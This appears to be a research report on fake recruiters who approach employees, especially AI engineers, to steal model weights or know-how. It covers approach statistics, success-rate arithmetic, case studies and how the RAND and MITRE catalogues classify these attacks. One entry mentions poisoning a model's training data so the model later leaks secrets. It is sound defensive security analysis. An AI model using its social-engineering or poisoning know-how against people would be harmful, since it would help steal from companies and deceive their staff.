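In December 2017 the head of Germany's domestic intelligence agency, the BfV, said that Chinese intelligence agents had targeted more than 10,000 Germans, mainly on LinkedIn. *German intelligence warns of increased Chinese cyberspying* (Grieshaber, 2017) reported that the agents posed as consultants, headhunters or researchers. The BfV also published details of some of the agents' profiles, including those of two supposed headhunters called Rachel Li and Allen Liu. China's foreign ministry denied the accusation, according to *LinkedIn Is China’s Newest Espionage Tool, German Spies Warn* (Meyer, 2017).

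It isn't clear whether all 10,000 people responded to the profiles. Meyer wrote that the profiles had "made contact with" them, while the South Tyrolean news site stol.it described attempts at contact, which could include LinkedIn requests that the target ignored. The number came from an investigation of Chinese activity between January and October 2017, and the BfV assumed that many more cases had gone unreported.

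The French figure comes from a report that intelligence agencies sent to their government in October 2018. The newspaper Le Figaro obtained the report. Bloomberg's *French Are Target of Widespread Spying by Chinese, Figaro Says* (2018) lists about 4,000 targets, 1,700 of them from national institutions. The others included scientists and senior managers at private companies.

In April 2021 the British security service MI5 said that fake profiles linked to hostile states had approached at least 10,000 UK nationals over the previous five years, according to BBC News' *MI5 warns of spies using LinkedIn to trick staff into spilling secrets*. In May 2022 the government launched an app for checking profiles, and its announcement, *New app to counter malicious approaches online*, put the number at more than 10,000 people "in the last year". In the same announcement, MI5's director general, Ken McCallum,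 mentioned 10,000 approaches without giving a period. The government probably reused MI5's 2021 total with the wrong dates. If so, the average was about 2,000 people a year, a fifth of the rate the announcement implies.

In 2023 McCallum raised the figure to more than 20,000 and attributed the approaches to Chinese agents. *How China spies on the UK* (Stallard, 2026) places all 20,000 within two and a half years, which would be about 8,000 a year. But MI5 had announced its first 10,000 roughly two and a half years before McCallum's update, so his figure may be a running total that includes them. In that case the rate was closer to 4,000 a year.

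| Announced | Period | Who made the approaches | People approached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, December 2017 | January to October 2017 | China | More than 10,000 |
| France, October 2018 | Not given | China | About 4,000 |
| UK, April 2021 | Five years | Hostile states | At least 10,000 |
| UK, May 2022 | "The last year", probably an error | Foreign spies and others | More than 10,000 |
| UK, 2023 | Two and a half years, or a running total | China | More than 20,000 |

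On either reading, the British rate at least doubled after 2021. Some of the increase may come from better reporting, because MI5 had spent those years asking people to report suspicious profiles. A service can count only the approaches it detects or hears about, so a country that looks harder will find more. For the same reason, the national counts are not good evidence that China was more interested in Germany than in France.

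The United States has no comparable public total. According to Air University, defence contractors sent a US security agency more than 26,000 reports of suspicious contacts in the 2022 financial year, but only some of the reports were connected to social media.

### How many approaches succeed

Official counts mostly don't separate approaches that failed at once from those that led to a friendly chat, a paid report or a stolen secret. BBC News reported that many of the people approached in Britain were thought to have engaged with the profiles at first, but this may only mean that they accepted a connection request.

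The French report is the exception. According to Bloomberg's summary, it found that China had compromised several hundred people. If that means 200 to 400 of the 4,000 targets, the success rate was between 5% and 10%, which would be very high for messages from strangers. But "compromised" could describe anyone from a manager who accepted a free trip to China to an official who sold documents. The agencies were also more likely to find out about people who became deeply involved with a recruiter than people who deleted the first message, so the true rate was probably lower.

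In *Geostrategically motivated co-option of social media*, an FIIA briefing paper, Aaltola (2019) acknowledges that it is difficult to evaluate how well mass recruitment works, but infers from its continued use that it works for China. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence is weak, since a method that needs few resources can survive with very few successes and an intelligence service may keep using a poor one out of habit.

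Security agencies do give a victim count for the malware route, saying that Contagious Interview infected more than 30,000 devices. At most about a quarter of those devices lost cryptocurrency, because 7,000 wallets were robbed and some may have been on the same device.

Those figures can't be compared directly with MI5's, because the agencies counted computers on which the attack had already worked, while MI5 counted people who might never have replied. The agencies didn't report how many developers the hackers had approached, so the success rate is unknown. Assuming one device per person, a rate of 1% would imply about three million approaches, and a rate of 10% about 300,000. The agencies also didn't report how many of the devices belonged to people who build AI models.

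### What British professionals do with strangers' requests

The University of Portsmouth has tried to measure how people respond to the first step, a request to connect. For *Economic espionage via fake social media profiles in the UK*, Button, Shepherd and Jung (2025) surveyed 2,000 British professionals who use social media for work. They asked what experience respondents had of suspicious profiles, whether they checked requests before accepting them, which sorts of people they accepted, and what attitudes they had to confidential information.

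About a quarter of respondents were poorly prepared because they either didn't check connection requests or accepted ones with warning signs. Some connected with everyone who asked. People who preferred contacts similar to themselves tended to reject profiles that looked like a spy's, while people who liked meeting different kinds of people were more susceptible. This is awkward for employers, because enjoying conversations with people outside their field may make engineers better at their jobs.

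In a survey reported by the University of Portsmouth (2025), 80% of respondents had seen profiles they thought were suspicious or fake, and 77% had received requests from strangers. More than half weren't confident that they could spot a fake. 22% didn't understand what counted as confidential information, and 17% didn't consider trade secrets important. The survey covered professionals in general, but these last two results are directly relevant to AI companies, where an engineer can give away know-how without noticing.

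The respondents came from a commercial survey panel, so they had signed up to answer questions online and may be more open to strangers than other professionals. They also described their own habits, and people who think they check every request may not do so on a busy day. They couldn't report the fake profiles that had fooled them, which matter most. The university's announcement calls fake profiles a leading cause of security breaches, but a study of connection requests can't show that, because someone who accepts a stranger's request has not yet given away a secret or opened a file.

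In an earlier Portsmouth survey of 1,000 professionals, from April 2022, 80% chose trolling and 80% chose fraud as motives behind fake profiles, compared with 64% for economic espionage. More than half couldn't name a state that used such profiles. From the same survey, the University of Portsmouth estimated that 16.8 million LinkedIn users may have accepted unknown contacts, including 1.6 million in sensitive industries. The 16.8 million is more than the 12.8 million professionals the university counted in the whole country in 2025. The researchers presumably applied the answers of 1,000 professionals to LinkedIn users in general, who may behave differently.

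The survey and MI5's count give a rough idea of how rare spies are among strangers on LinkedIn. If 77% of Britain's 12.8 million professionals have received a request from a stranger, that is nearly 10 million people. MI5 knew of just over 20,000 approaches, or about one for every 500 of those people. Most strangers on LinkedIn are salespeople, real recruiters, ordinary scammers or people who want a job. Spies look for people with valuable access, so those people face worse odds, but even they will probably meet far more honest strangers than spies. A warning to distrust every stranger will therefore be wrong nearly every time, and they may soon ignore it.

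### How many LinkedIn accounts are fake

LinkedIn publishes much larger numbers. Fraud Blocker, which sells anti-fraud software, has collected them from the site's transparency reports.

| First half of | Stopped at registration | Restricted before anyone reported them | Removed after users' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 11.6 million | 3.7 million | 85,700 |
| 2023 | 42.5 million | 15.1 million | 196,000 |
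| 2025 | 61.2 million | 22.2 million | 385,900 |

LinkedIn acted against nearly 84 million fake accounts in the first half of 2025, more than five times as many as in the first half of 2021. It learned of fewer than one in 200 of them from users. Fraud Blocker's table agrees with Besedo's *Fake Accounts Are Getting Way More Common on LinkedIn (Data)*, which gives more than 121 million for all of 2023. Fraud Blocker also claims there were more than 200 million bots in 2024, but the figures in its table for the two halves of that year add up to 187 million.

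Spies may have run almost none of these accounts. Smalley (2026), in *LinkedIn wins court order blocking mass scraping of user data*, reported that LinkedIn accused two related software companies of creating millions of fake accounts just to copy data from people's profiles. One such business could account for more fake profiles than all the world's intelligence services. Ordinary job scammers add many more. TechSpot describes a volunteer who found 60,000 fake job listings on LinkedIn in two years, or about 80 a day.

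A rising total may mean that people are creating more fake accounts, that LinkedIn is catching more of them, or both. More recent figures are ambiguous in the same way. *LinkedIn increases push against inauthentic activity* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that LinkedIn's number of active users in the EU has stayed flat while the company has intensified its work against low-quality AI-generated material ("AI slop").

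The accounts LinkedIn misses matter most for a fake recruiter approach, and it can't count them. LinkedIn alleged that the software companies' accounts usually lasted only a few hours, although each could copy hundreds of profiles in that time. That is long enough to find possible targets, but a spy who wants to build trust over weeks of friendly conversation needs an account that lasts, perhaps one that belongs to a real person.

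### When a 1% success rate is enough

Luke de Pulford, who runs the Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China, a group of politicians critical of Beijing, told The Times that China sends tens of thousands of messages and considers the effort worthwhile if "one or two come back". *How Chinese spies seek state secrets with LinkedIn ‘headhunters’* presents this as his opinion rather than a measurement, but the arithmetic is sound.

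If each approach independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* approaches fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a success rate of 1% and 200 approaches, that is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

| Success rate per approach | 10 approaches | 50 approaches | 200 approaches | 1,000 approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
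| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The result depends heavily on what counts as a success. In an invented example, 10% of targets reply, a fifth of those write a paid report, and 5% of the report writers hand over something secret. The overall rate is then 0.1%, and 200 approaches have an 18% chance of producing at least one secret. The malware route has fewer steps. If 10% reply and a fifth of those run the file, the rate is 2%, and 200 approaches have a 98% chance of infecting at least one computer.

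A low reply rate is also less useful to an attacker who needs a particular kind of person. One or two replies from 20,000 messages is a rate of at most 0.01%. A service that wants political gossip from anyone in Westminster can make up for that by sending more messages. But an attacker who wants a particular company's model weights may have only a few hundred suitable targets, and at a rate of 0.01%, 200 messages would have only about a 2% chance of getting even one reply. The attacker would have to write much better messages or settle for people with less direct access to the weights.

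Approaches aren't independent. Engineers at one company talk to each other and may all receive the same clumsy message, so when one sees through it, the others often do too. Suppose the cover story is good half the time, in which case each approach has a 2% chance of working, and the rest of the time nobody believes it. The average success rate is still 1%, but the chance of at least one success in 200 approaches is 49%, compared with 87% if the approaches were independent.

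Dependence can also help the attacker if he learns from his failures. Suppose he plans 200 approaches and uses what he learns from the first 100 to double his success rate from 1% to 2% for the rest. His chance of at least one success in all 200 is then about 95% instead of 87%. After an early success, he can also use the first victim's account or name to approach her colleagues. This doesn't affect his chance of getting a first victim, but it makes a second and third more likely.

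Sending more messages also makes a report more likely. If each recipient has a 2% chance of reporting the message, 200 approaches will produce at least one report 98% of the time. Aaltola points out that a mass campaign is likely to attract the attention of the target country's intelligence service, and that some promising recruits may then be working for that service. A report can be used to warn everyone who hasn't replied yet, though it comes too late for an engineer who has already run the file. An attacker therefore has to choose between sending many messages, which raises the chance of both success and discovery, and sending a few good ones.

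### Reported approaches to people who work on AI

In a convincing case of a fake recruiter targeting AI engineers, the target would work on AI, the pretext would be a job or contract, and evidence would link the approach to a spy or an organised group of hackers. None of the cases here clearly meets all three criteria.

| Case | Did the targets work on AI? | Was the pretext a job? | Who was behind it? |
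|---|---|---|---|
| The Smiao network, 2025 | One example on a website suggests that some did | Yes | Probably Chinese intelligence |
| Headhunter profiles, 2025 | Some worked at Amazon and Meta, in unknown jobs | Probably | Chinese intelligence, according to MI5 |
| Phishing at OpenAI, 2024 | They worked for an AI company | No | A group probably based in China |
| Offer of an AI security post, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
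| Romantic and investor approaches | Mostly unclear | No | China and Russia, according to interviewees |

The Smiao network is the case people are most likely to cite. The Japan Times quoted Max Lesser of FDD as saying the network's fake firms were targeting "former government employees and AI researchers". FDD had good evidence for the first group. Its study documents advertisements for people with government experience, policy analysts, a human rights researcher and an investigative journalist. Another advertisement openly addressed laid-off government employees.

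There is much less published evidence that AI researchers have been targeted. The website of Dustrategy, one of the fake firms, listed three "case studies" of people it had supposedly placed or could place in jobs: a networking specialist, a geopolitical risk analyst and an AI researcher. FDD inferred that the firm probably wanted people with similar experience. By 18 March 2025 the case studies had disappeared. Dustrategy had copied much of its site from a real staffing company, so the AI researcher might have been included only to make the firm look like a modern headhunter. Lesser may have had other evidence, but the case study doesn't show that anyone at the firm wrote to an AI researcher.

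A stronger lead involves two LinkedIn profiles that reportedly tried to contact employees of Amazon and Meta. GB News' *China launches 'covert and calculated' effort to recruit British MPs... using LinkedIn* reports this, citing The Telegraph. MI5 had named the profiles, Amanda Qiu and Shirly Shen, in an espionage alert to members of Parliament and their staff in November 2025, and linked them to China's Ministry of State Security. According to Stallard, Qiu supposedly ran a headhunting firm in Beijing, and Shen described herself as a "Global Headhunter" in Hong Kong.

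Amazon and Meta both develop large AI models, and in this case a security service had named the recruiters. But both companies also employ huge numbers of people whose work doesn't involve AI. Most of the other reported targets were civil servants, think-tank staff and party officials, so the spies may have wanted the companies' lobbyists or policy experts. This would be much better evidence if we knew the job title of even one of the employees.

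In the best-documented case of attackers targeting an AI company's own staff, they posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help, not as recruiters. The group, called SweetSpecter and probably based in China, emailed OpenAI employees in 2024 with attachments containing malware that could take screenshots and steal data. *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (Fiegerman, 2024) reports that OpenAI found its existing security had stopped the emails before they reached employees' corporate inboxes.

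In May of that year the security company Proofpoint had described a very similar attack on fewer than ten people connected to a leading American AI organisation, which it didn't name. According to Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack*, a Chinese-speaking group pretended to be a user with a problem and promised further details in an attached archive. The two accounts probably describe the same campaign, so they shouldn't be counted separately.

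The group picked out a few people at an AI company and wrote a message to suit their work, which takes the same kind of research as a fake job offer. The attack therefore shows interest in the people a fake recruiter would target, but it doesn't show that the group would have used a fake recruiter. A request for technical help also has an advantage, because an employee may open the attachment on her work computer as part of her job.

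A supposed recruiter offered Trent an AI security job, but nobody has linked the approach to a state. The offer included a base salary of $310,000 to $400,000, a bonus of 40% to 60%, and shares worth $700,000 to $1.4 million over four years, for a total of about $610,000 to $990,000 a year. Trent could not find the job on the company's websites or any sign that the recruiter worked there, and he took an early request for his email address as another warning. He treated the offer as hostile before any file arrived. The sender could have been a spy, a thief after his passwords, or somebody planning to charge him a fee.

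Reports of romantic and investor approaches are harder still to assess. Ynetnews' *Chinese and Russian 'honeytrap' spies target US tech workers, report shows* summarises a Times investigation that drew on interviews with five American intelligence experts. One of them, James Mulvenon, said he was getting large numbers of sophisticated LinkedIn requests from young, attractive Chinese women. He advises companies about investing in China, so spies would have good reason to target him, but romance scammers also use such profiles. Another source described a Russian woman who had supposedly married an American aerospace engineer to spy on him. The source called this tactic very common but gave no number.

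The article also covers start-up competitions that persuade founders to disclose business plans, and it cites a criminal case about stolen Tesla trade secrets. It doesn't identify an AI laboratory that lost anything to a romantic partner or a fake investor. The experts may know of cases they can't discuss. Until someone publishes one, their accounts justify looking for such approaches but can't establish how often they happen.

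Official warnings provide little evidence about the targeting of AI engineers. The Five Eyes bulletin doesn't name them, although the "privileged military, political and economic intelligence" that ICIJ says the recruiters want could include an AI company's secrets. In 2022 McCallum came closer when he listed people in government, high-tech business and academia as targets. After the alert of November 2025, Britain's security minister listed parliamentary staff, economists, think-tank employees, consultants and officials, but not engineers.

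Even so, AI engineers resemble the people these attackers approach. Yeo's handlers asked him for non-public information about AI, and North Korean hackers already send coding tests to software developers by the thousand. An AI engineer looking for freelance work could easily receive one from someone who doesn't know what her employer's model weights are worth. Fake recruiters have therefore very likely contacted some AI engineers, but it is much less certain that anyone has run a campaign to reach model weights this way.

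### Why silence tells us little

AI companies disclose some attacks. OpenAI reported the 2024 phishing attack and both of the 2026 package compromises. But there are good reasons to think it would be less likely to report a fake recruiter, so the absence of such a report offers little reassurance.

The phishing emails and infected packages reached systems that OpenAI controlled and could examine. But a recruiter's messages usually arrive in an engineer's personal account, and she may not want her manager to know she answered one. If she reports it, the company may prefer to watch the recruiter quietly, as the House committee did when its staff member received an offer. It may also have promised investigators not to publish anything. An engineer who believes the consulting work was genuine has no reason to report it.

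If a company would rarely disclose a serious fake recruiter campaign against its engineers, its silence is only weak evidence that it hasn't found one. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that it has. Silence lowers that chance to 44% if the company would disclose one campaign in five, and to 17% if it would disclose four in five. One in five seems closer to the truth for fake recruiter campaigns. Companies are more likely to disclose malware that affects customers, because they have to tell those customers what to do.

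A lack of public reports isn't evidence of a successful secret campaign, because attackers may have found that AI engineers ignore them or that taking over a software package is easier. Spies may also get what they want from conferences, published papers or employees who approach them first.

### Real job offers from rival companies

Rival companies also try to hire AI engineers, which makes a spy's offer harder to recognise. An honest headhunter may contact an engineer without warning, decline to name the client, offer high pay and ask for her personal email address. The pay that made Trent suspicious might look normal to a senior AI researcher. A real interviewer may also ask her to explain how she solved a difficult problem at work, and a rival can learn something valuable from her answer even without intending to steal anything.

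Some companies hide who they are while offering a genuine job. In March 2025 Taiwan's Ministry of Justice Investigation Bureau said it was investigating 11 Chinese companies for illegally recruiting Taiwanese technology workers. It accused SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, of using a company based in Samoa as cover to set up a subsidiary in Taiwan and hire engineers there. These are allegations, and the targets worked mainly on chips and other hardware, not on AI models. But AI companies in other countries could use the same arrangement.

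An engineer hired in this way gets a real salary, desk and colleagues, but she doesn't know, at least at first, who employs her. The employer gains her skills and whatever she remembers of her old company's methods, so it may not need to ask her for documents or infect her laptop. If she never took a file, it can be very hard to distinguish her former employer's secrets from the expertise she developed over years of work.

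This distorts the counts in both directions, because engineers may report honest headhunters as spies or mistake spies for ordinary headhunters. Theft can also happen without a recruiter. Fiegerman notes that in March 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets for a Chinese firm. Counting every such case as fake recruitment would exaggerate the problem, but counting only false job offers would miss employers that offer real jobs while disguising who they are.

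## Where do catalogues of attacks place the fake recruiter?

A company that can't tell how often fake recruiters approach its engineers can still ask what those recruiters could achieve. Security teams often answer this by going through a catalogue of attacks and checking whether their defences would stop each one. This works well for a threat that has its own entry, but a team can easily miss one that no entry quite covers or that belongs to several.

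### RAND's two catalogues

RAND's 2024 study of model weights groups 38 ways to steal them, which it calls attack vectors, into nine categories. The attacks range from guessing passwords to seizing a data centre by military force. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, and looked for real cases of each attack. It kept an attack on the list if it found a real case, if several experts said unpublished cases existed, or if most of the experts who commented thought the attack was new but likely.

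Five of the 38 attacks come under human intelligence: bribing or persuading an employee, threatening one, getting a trained spy hired, gaining financial or legal power over the company, and using access the company has approved.

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the catalogue to know-how. Their list has 44 attacks in the same nine categories, and they mark six as new. Four of the six involve watching people or getting them to talk: surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, and elicitation (drawing out secrets in conversation). The other two are the risk from former employees and corrupting an AI model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets. Most of these attacks would have added little to the earlier list, because weights are too large to leak in conversation.

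The 2026 list also includes seduction and "front operations and ruses", which aren't in RAND's 2024 table, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't mark them as new.

### Seven entries for one recruiter

Some of the entries relevant to a fake recruiter are outside human intelligence, the obvious category. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues group some attacks by method, others by target, and others by the access the attacker needs. They give an attack its own entry only if it requires different security measures from the rest, so a fake recruiter who uses the same story for several attacks can fall under several entries.

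| Entry in the 2026 list | Category | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | Compromising existing credentials | The malware route, when the recruiter persuades the target to run a file |
| Elicitation of insights | Human intelligence | The recruitment route, while the target doesn't know she is giving away secrets |
| Bribes and cooperation | Human intelligence | The recruitment route, once she knowingly sells information or does favours |
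| Extortion | Human intelligence | The recruitment route, if the recruiter uses earlier favours as a threat |
| Seduction | Human intelligence | Either route, but only if the recruiter also starts a romance |
| Risks from former employees | Human intelligence | The recruitment route, if the target has left the company |
| Front operations and ruses | Supply chain attacks | The cover company, in either route |

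Elicitation best matches the early stages of the recruitment route. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe it as a seemingly innocent conversation, in person or online, with someone who doesn't know she is a target. The definition doesn't mention payment, but a paid consulting call works the same way.

"Bribes and cooperation" covers people who act for an attacker because of money, persuasion or their own beliefs. Unlike in elicitation, the target knows what the attacker wants. Suppose the engineer in the invented case is writing her fourth report for the same client when she realises that he wants her employer's secrets. If she carries on, the attack changes from elicitation to "bribes and cooperation", although the recruiter has done nothing new. A company that uses training against elicitation and background checks against bribery might not notice that it needs both for the same person.

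Social engineering fits the malware route, but it is slightly odd that the catalogue lists it under credentials, because the attacker first gets the target to run a program and may then steal a password. The catalogue has a category for running unauthorised code, but its three entries all concern software flaws: those with a patch that the company hasn't installed, those without a complete patch, and those nobody has reported. An attacker who sends a malicious coding test needs none of these, because the engineer runs the program herself. A team that looked only in that category could conclude that keeping its software up to date was enough.

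Front operations are a looser match. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have in mind false suppliers, contractors, investors and research partners that deal with the AI company. A fake recruiter's cover company usually deals only with the engineer and claims to be buying her services, not selling its own, so the AI company's purchasing department may never hear of it, however carefully it checks suppliers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also associate complex front operations with well-resourced intelligence services, but a cover company can be as simple as a copied website with a false address.

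### The attacker scale and the security levels

RAND ranks attacks by the resources behind them. Its operational capacity scale has five levels, each describing roughly the most resources an operation at that level could use.

| Level | People and time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
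| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | Many state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 leading specialists, several years | $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, should probably stop most operations at the operational capacity level with the same number, though RAND says only that SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. For each level, RAND describes a benchmark, a set of measures that experts would expect to find, but doesn't intend it as a compliance standard.

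Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add a separate set of levels for know-how, which builds on the levels for weights. A company can choose a different level for each. It might protect its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

The scale classifies operations rather than the countries or groups behind them, and a state can run a very cheap operation. A borrowed company name and a few job advertisements would fit within OC1's budget. The $25,000 that Mallory received would exceed OC2's budget but is only a fortieth of OC3's. If ClearSky was right that dozens of people worked on Dream Job, the operation's staff was between OC3's and OC4's in size.

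A persuasive recruiter who can't hack is harder to place. RAND describes the people at the lowest three levels of its scale by their expertise in information security, and first mentions skill in human intelligence at OC4. But someone with no technical skill can hold a friendly consulting call and pay for a report. A company that reads the scale literally might assume that only a major intelligence service would try this.

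The benchmarks for know-how have a similar gap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include security training for researchers at level 2, but they don't require staff to disclose relationships that could create a conflict or a risk of coercion until level 4, and then only staff with access to the most sensitive know-how. The benchmarks might therefore not require an engineer at a level 3 company to mention a generous consulting client, though her contract might. Reviews of social media profiles also first appear at level 4.

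The burden on staff probably explains much of this. The authors expect levels 1 and 2 to impose little, while level 4 includes restrictions on travel and remote work, and staff at level 5 might have to live at or next to the workplace. A company may reasonably decide that protecting know-how isn't worth that much intrusion into people's lives, but fake recruiters would remain inexpensive and just as hard to spot.

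### How the experts rated these attacks

RAND scored the feasibility of each of its 38 attacks from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for each level of attacker. The score is a rough judgement of how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with only SL1 security. It accounts for whether the attackers would have the necessary skill and accept the cost and risk. It assumes the operation is carried out by whichever attacker at that level is best at that attack.

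An attack succeeds in this sense if it directly helps someone steal the weights, even if the thief still needs other attacks to get them. A fake recruiter has probably succeeded if he infects the laptop of an engineer who runs the serving machines, although he may still be far from reaching the weight files. He hasn't succeeded if the device he infects has no useful permissions.

A single operation can approach many people, so an attack that fails on almost everyone may still deserve a high score. The score therefore doesn't measure the chance that a particular engineer will fall for a fake job.

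The 2026 scores are even harder to read as probabilities. Experts answered yes or no on whether each attack was feasible, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combined the answers into a score on a five-point scale. If eight of ten experts say yes, for instance, a simple conversion gives about 4. That score reflects how many experts consider the attack feasible, not how often they think it works.

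The participants rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for attackers at every level. They thought even an OC1 amateur could use social engineering or exploit the risks posed by former employees, because both depend more on mistakes by people and companies than on the attacker's technical skill. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix is about how to divide secrets among teams, so readers can't compare the score for elicitation with those for bribery or seduction.

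Participants worried most about human intelligence, but that topic covered more than the seven attacks in the catalogue's category of the same name. When the researchers coded the workshop discussions, they defined human intelligence to include social engineering, insider threats, surveillance and coercion. A participant who worried mainly about malicious files from fake recruiters could have added to the topic's total. The finding is relevant to fake recruiters because it covers both paid reports and malware, but it doesn't show that experts fear the first more than the second. Only three of the 20 participants had expertise in human intelligence attacks.

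The experts in the 2024 study agreed less. Their opinions varied relatively little on digital attacks, including the credentials category, which contains social engineering, the main entry for the malware route. Their opinions varied widely on supply chain attacks and on human intelligence, the category that contains bribery, the study's closest entry for the recruitment route.

RAND's scores are a rough average of expert opinion, so a score of 3 could mean that everyone thought an attack moderately feasible, or that half thought it easy and half thought it nearly impossible. A company should treat those two results differently, and in the second case it would want to know why the experts disagreed. Secrecy may be part of the reason, since many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. Experts with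 intelligence experience may have been thinking of cases that others had never heard of.

The two studies are compatible, because experts can disagree about how easily a state could bribe someone to steal weights and still agree that conversations pose a serious risk of leaking know-how. Even in 2024, experts generally agreed that company insiders were a significant source of risk.

### Dream Job in the MITRE catalogue

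The MITRE catalogue changes more often than RAND's lists. The current version, version 20, came out on 13 October 2026. According to the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the part about company networks contains 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. A tactic is something an attacker wants to achieve, such as staying hidden. A technique is a way of achieving it, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique.

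Version 19, published on 28 April, had already changed how the catalogue classifies fake recruiters. According to the April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), it split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment and added a technique called Social Engineering. *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide from Elastic, which sells attack-detection software, places this technique under Stealth. Impersonation, a separate technique in an earlier copy of MITRE's Dream Job entry, is now a sub-technique of Social Engineering.

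Version 19 of the catalogue also has an entry on how attackers prepare content for phishing and social engineering. According to the entry, as reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre connected with MITRE, attackers may use AI to research people and invent pretexts.

MITRE's *Operation Dream Job (C0022)* matches the campaign to 55 techniques and sub-techniques in version 19 of ATT&CK. The table below lines up some of them with the cyber kill chain of Lockheed Martin, the American defence company whose name the hackers used in some of their job offers. The chain's seven steps are reconnaissance, weaponisation (preparing the malware), delivery, exploitation (getting the malware to run), installation (keeping access), command and control (sending the malware orders) and actions on objectives (such as stealing data). The last column shows what happens in the fake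 recruitment at each step.

| What the Dream Job hackers did | MITRE catalogue, version 19 | Kill chain | Recruitment route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked for suitable employees on LinkedIn | Social Media (T1593.001), Identify Roles (T1591.004) | Reconnaissance | The same, or the recruiter collects CVs |
| Created false recruiter profiles and email addresses | Social Media Accounts (T1585.001), Email Accounts (T1585.002) | No clear place | The same, often with a cover company |
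| Developed malware | Malware (T1587.001) | Weaponisation | Nothing |
| Wrote to targets about a job | Spearphishing via Service (T1566.003) | Delivery | A message or advertisement, with no malicious file |
| Posed as recruiters, talked to targets and interviewed them | Impersonation (T1684.001) | Part of delivery | Interviews, trial reports, payments and larger requests |
| Got a target to open a file | Malicious File (T1204.002) | Exploitation | Nothing |
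| Made the computer run their program regularly | Scheduled Task (T1053.005) | Installation | Nothing, though the relationship continues |
| Sent instructions over the web | Web Protocols (T1071.001) | Command and control | The recruiter asks for another report |
| Listed accounts and guessed administrators' passwords | Domain Account (T1087.002), Brute Force (T1110) | Actions on objectives | The recruiter may ask who approves access |
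| Uploaded stolen data to Dropbox | Exfiltration to Cloud Storage (T1567.002) | Actions on objectives | The target sends a report or talks on a call |

MITRE describes the technical steps in great detail. Three of the 55 entries cover ways for the malware to check whether a security researcher is examining it. Another records that some of the malware wouldn't run on computers set to Korean, Japanese or Chinese. Phishing by attachment, by link and through LinkedIn have separate entries.

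MITRE puts days or weeks of conversation under a single entry, Impersonation. Its note on the entry mentions LinkedIn messages and interviews, but not how the hackers chose when to send a file, encouraged reluctant targets or phoned to help with technical problems. The kill chain is even less detailed, because it counts the whole conversation as part of delivering the file.

This imbalance makes sense because security teams use the MITRE catalogue to decide what to look for on their computers and networks. They can write a rule to detect a suspicious scheduled task, but not a friendly call to an engineer's own phone. More entries for flattery, patience and technical support might describe Dream Job better without helping anyone detect it.

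The new category, Stealth, is still an awkward fit for a fake recruiter, who uses a false identity to avoid suspicion but also to get a reply, arrange an interview and persuade the target to open a file. A team that thinks of impersonation mainly as a way to hide may give too little thought to what the recruiter wants the target to do.

### Where a paid report leaves the table

The recruitment route starts in almost the same way as Dream Job. The recruiter finds a suitable person, creates a false identity and makes contact. The recruiter then asks for a report, whereas the Dream Job hackers would send a file.

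Suppose the engineer in the invented case writes two pages about cleaning training data. She works from memory, at home, on her own laptop, and emails the report to her client for $800. Nobody has run malware or logged in without permission, and no file has left her employer's network. The company's security software could work perfectly and still miss the report, because none of this happened on a computer it monitors.

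In kill chain terms, the attack has gone almost straight from reconnaissance to theft. We could call the recruiter's next request "command and control", but only as a metaphor, since he is asking a person, who can refuse.

The closest technique in the MITRE catalogue is probably Phishing for Information, which covers messages meant to obtain information rather than to run code. MITRE treats the information as preparation for an attack. This fits a recruiter who wants model weights and asks who approves access to the serving machines, because the answer helps someone break in later. The fit is much weaker when the recruiter wants know-how, because a useful description of a training method may be all he came for.

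The two routes can also meet again. If the recruiter later sends a coding test, the rest of the Dream Job column applies. If the engineer agrees to copy internal documents, her employer at least has a chance of noticing, though its records may show only that she opened files she uses every week.

RAND didn't organise its 2024 list around the MITRE catalogue because it wanted to focus on the theft of weights and avoid terms that readers outside cybersecurity wouldn't know. It also included attacks that don't take place on computers, such as bribing an engineer. The 2024 list has no entry for an engineer who gives away know-how without realising it, but the 2026 list does.

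### Combining the entries

No catalogue has an entry for fake recruiters, but it may be unfair to fault them for this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their entries as "individual techniques, not complete operations" and expect attackers to combine them. RAND says that the attacks it lists are only part of a kill chain, and that rating them separately leaves out an attacker's ability to combine them creatively. MITRE already combines techniques when it describes a campaign such as Dream Job. An entry for every possible combination would make the lists far too long to use.

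This answers much of the objection for the malware route. For example, a few entries from the 2026 list together give a good description of how hackers got in to steal from DMM Bitcoin. Social engineering covers the fake test that a Ginco employee received, the credentials category explicitly includes cookies like the ones the hackers stole, and Ginco itself belongs under vendors with access to information.

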